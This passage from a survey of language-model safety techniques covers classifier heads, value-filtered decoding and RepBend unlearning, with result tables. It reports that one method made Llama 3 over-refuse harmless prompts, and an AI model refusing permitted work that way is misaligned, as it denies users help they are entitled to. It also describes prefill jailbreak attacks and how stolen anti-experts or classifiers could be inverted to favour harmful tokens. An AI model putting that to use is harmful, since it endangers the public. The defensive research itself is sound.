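The results on contradiction are more relevant to deception, because a contradiction can consist entirely of harmless words. But a chatbot that forgets what it said earlier is not lying. On safety, human judges confirmed the improvement but were stricter than the classifier. They rated 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe (71%), compared with 54 (36%) for the ordinary chatbot.

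DIRECTOR does not show that a model can learn to recognise toxicity without being able to produce it. The chatbot had trained on Reddit conversations and was already toxic. Training on the bad examples also changed both the new head and the rest of the network, which the two heads share. When the researchers froze the language model, the share of safe replies reached only 77.5%.

A developer with tagged text could try something similar by training the model to predict the tag but not the words that follow it. The model would still read those words as context for later predictions, so it might learn something about how to write them.

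### Filtering by how the answer is likely to end

Arora and colleagues' classifier evaluates the text so far. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network, trained to predict from the main model's internal activity whether the finished answer will be safe if the model continues normally. The decoder draws several candidate tokens and accepts the first whose predicted chance of a safe answer is at least $c$. If none qualifies, it takes the candidate with the highest chance.

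This avoids two weaknesses of Safe Beam Search. A fixed threshold can keep every candidate when all of them are harmless, instead of always discarding half. And because the prediction covers the whole answer, the decoder could in principle reject "The gearbox has a" before the false claim appears.

The threshold also limits unnecessary interventions. If the predictions are exact, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

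$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of answering a prompt safely, and the average covers prompts that received safe answers. If $p$ is 90% for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 3%. Real predictions contain errors, so the researchers adjust the threshold on a held-out set of safe answers to meet a chosen limit.

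They compared the filter with controlled decoding, which uses the same predictions to reweight every token. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers on three sets of safety prompts.

| Prompts | Ordinary decoding | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Limit on disturbed safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 65 |

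Judging by the last column, the method seems less selective than its name suggests. The researchers report that the rate of interventions on safe answers closely followed the chosen limit, so the filter probably intervened in around half of the safe answers or more at these settings. But an intervention can be as small as one replaced token, and the filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than those of rival methods. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the test would not reveal mistakes it made in both roles.

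Both methods need examples of the behaviour. Einbinder and colleagues could collect theirs from the models' own unsafe answers, which are common enough on these prompts. A model that rarely deceives would produce few examples, and a judge would have to recognise them.

### Removing the behaviour after training

Unlearning tries to leave the released model with neither a switch nor a bad mode. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, trained an adapter that changes a chat model's internal activity on harmful text. Their method, RepBend, minimises

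$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert - a\lVert v_u\rVert - b\,\text{sim}(A_u) + k\,\text{KL}$$

Here $v_s$ is the change in the model's activity on safe text and $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text, so training keeps $v_s$ small and makes $v_u$ large. The similarity term makes the model's activity on different harmful prompts more alike, which encourages it to refuse consistently. The last term keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to the original ones, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ set the balance.

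The researchers tested eight attacks, some of which required access to the weights. The table gives average attack success rates and average scores on eight tests of general ability, in percent.

| Method | Mistral 7B: attacks | Ability | Llama 3 8B: attacks | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 59.2 | 34.0 | 67.1 |
| Subtracting the weight changes of a harmful model | 23.1 | 53.1 | 29.7 | 57.4 |
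| Negative preference optimisation | 5.8 | 53.9 | 10.6 | 66.7 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 57.7 | 3.1 | 65.9 |

Subtracting weights worked better here than in Smirnov's experiment, but it was the least effective of the three methods in the table and reduced ability the most. Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from bad answers, made Llama 3 refuse too much. The model answered only 43% of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 92% before training and 89% with RepBend.

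RepBend also resisted attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of a harmful answer. These attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on Mistral and about 4% on Llama 3. In one example, the model continued the attacker's opening with random words, so the training had affected more than whether the model refuses at the start.

But Yousefpour and colleagues report that fine-tuning a RepBend-trained model on unsafe data restores the harmful content, a weakness they consider common to unlearning methods. RepBend therefore makes misuse harder for someone who only writes prompts, and delays someone who can train the weights. Removing the bad mode also leaves little for negative guidance to steer away from if new failures appear. The tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so they do not show whether the same training would remove deception.

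### If the operator's files leak

Keeping a mode private protects the public only as long as the operator's files aren't leaked or stolen. An anti-expert or adapter is especially exposed because every server that uses guidance has to run it for every token. If the main model is already public, a thief needs only the adapter, which may be a small file. With a separate anti-expert, the thief could change the decoding formula to add its prediction instead of subtracting it.

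A developer who distils guided output can keep the tagged original offline, since the released model doesn't need it. Deleting the original would remove it as a target, but the developer would then have to retrain the bad mode to correct a later failure. For RepBend and other unlearning methods, the dangerous file is the model from before the removal. Deleting that file helps only if no other copy exists, and anyone can still download the original Llama and Mistral models.

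The bad examples need protection too. Liu and colleagues needed only a few hundred comments to train their toxic anti-expert, so a thief with the training data could quickly rebuild a simple bad mode. A stolen classifier is less useful without a capable model, but a thief who has one could reverse the classifier's scores to favour the tokens most likely to lead to harm. How much misbehaviour this would produce depends on what the language model can already write.
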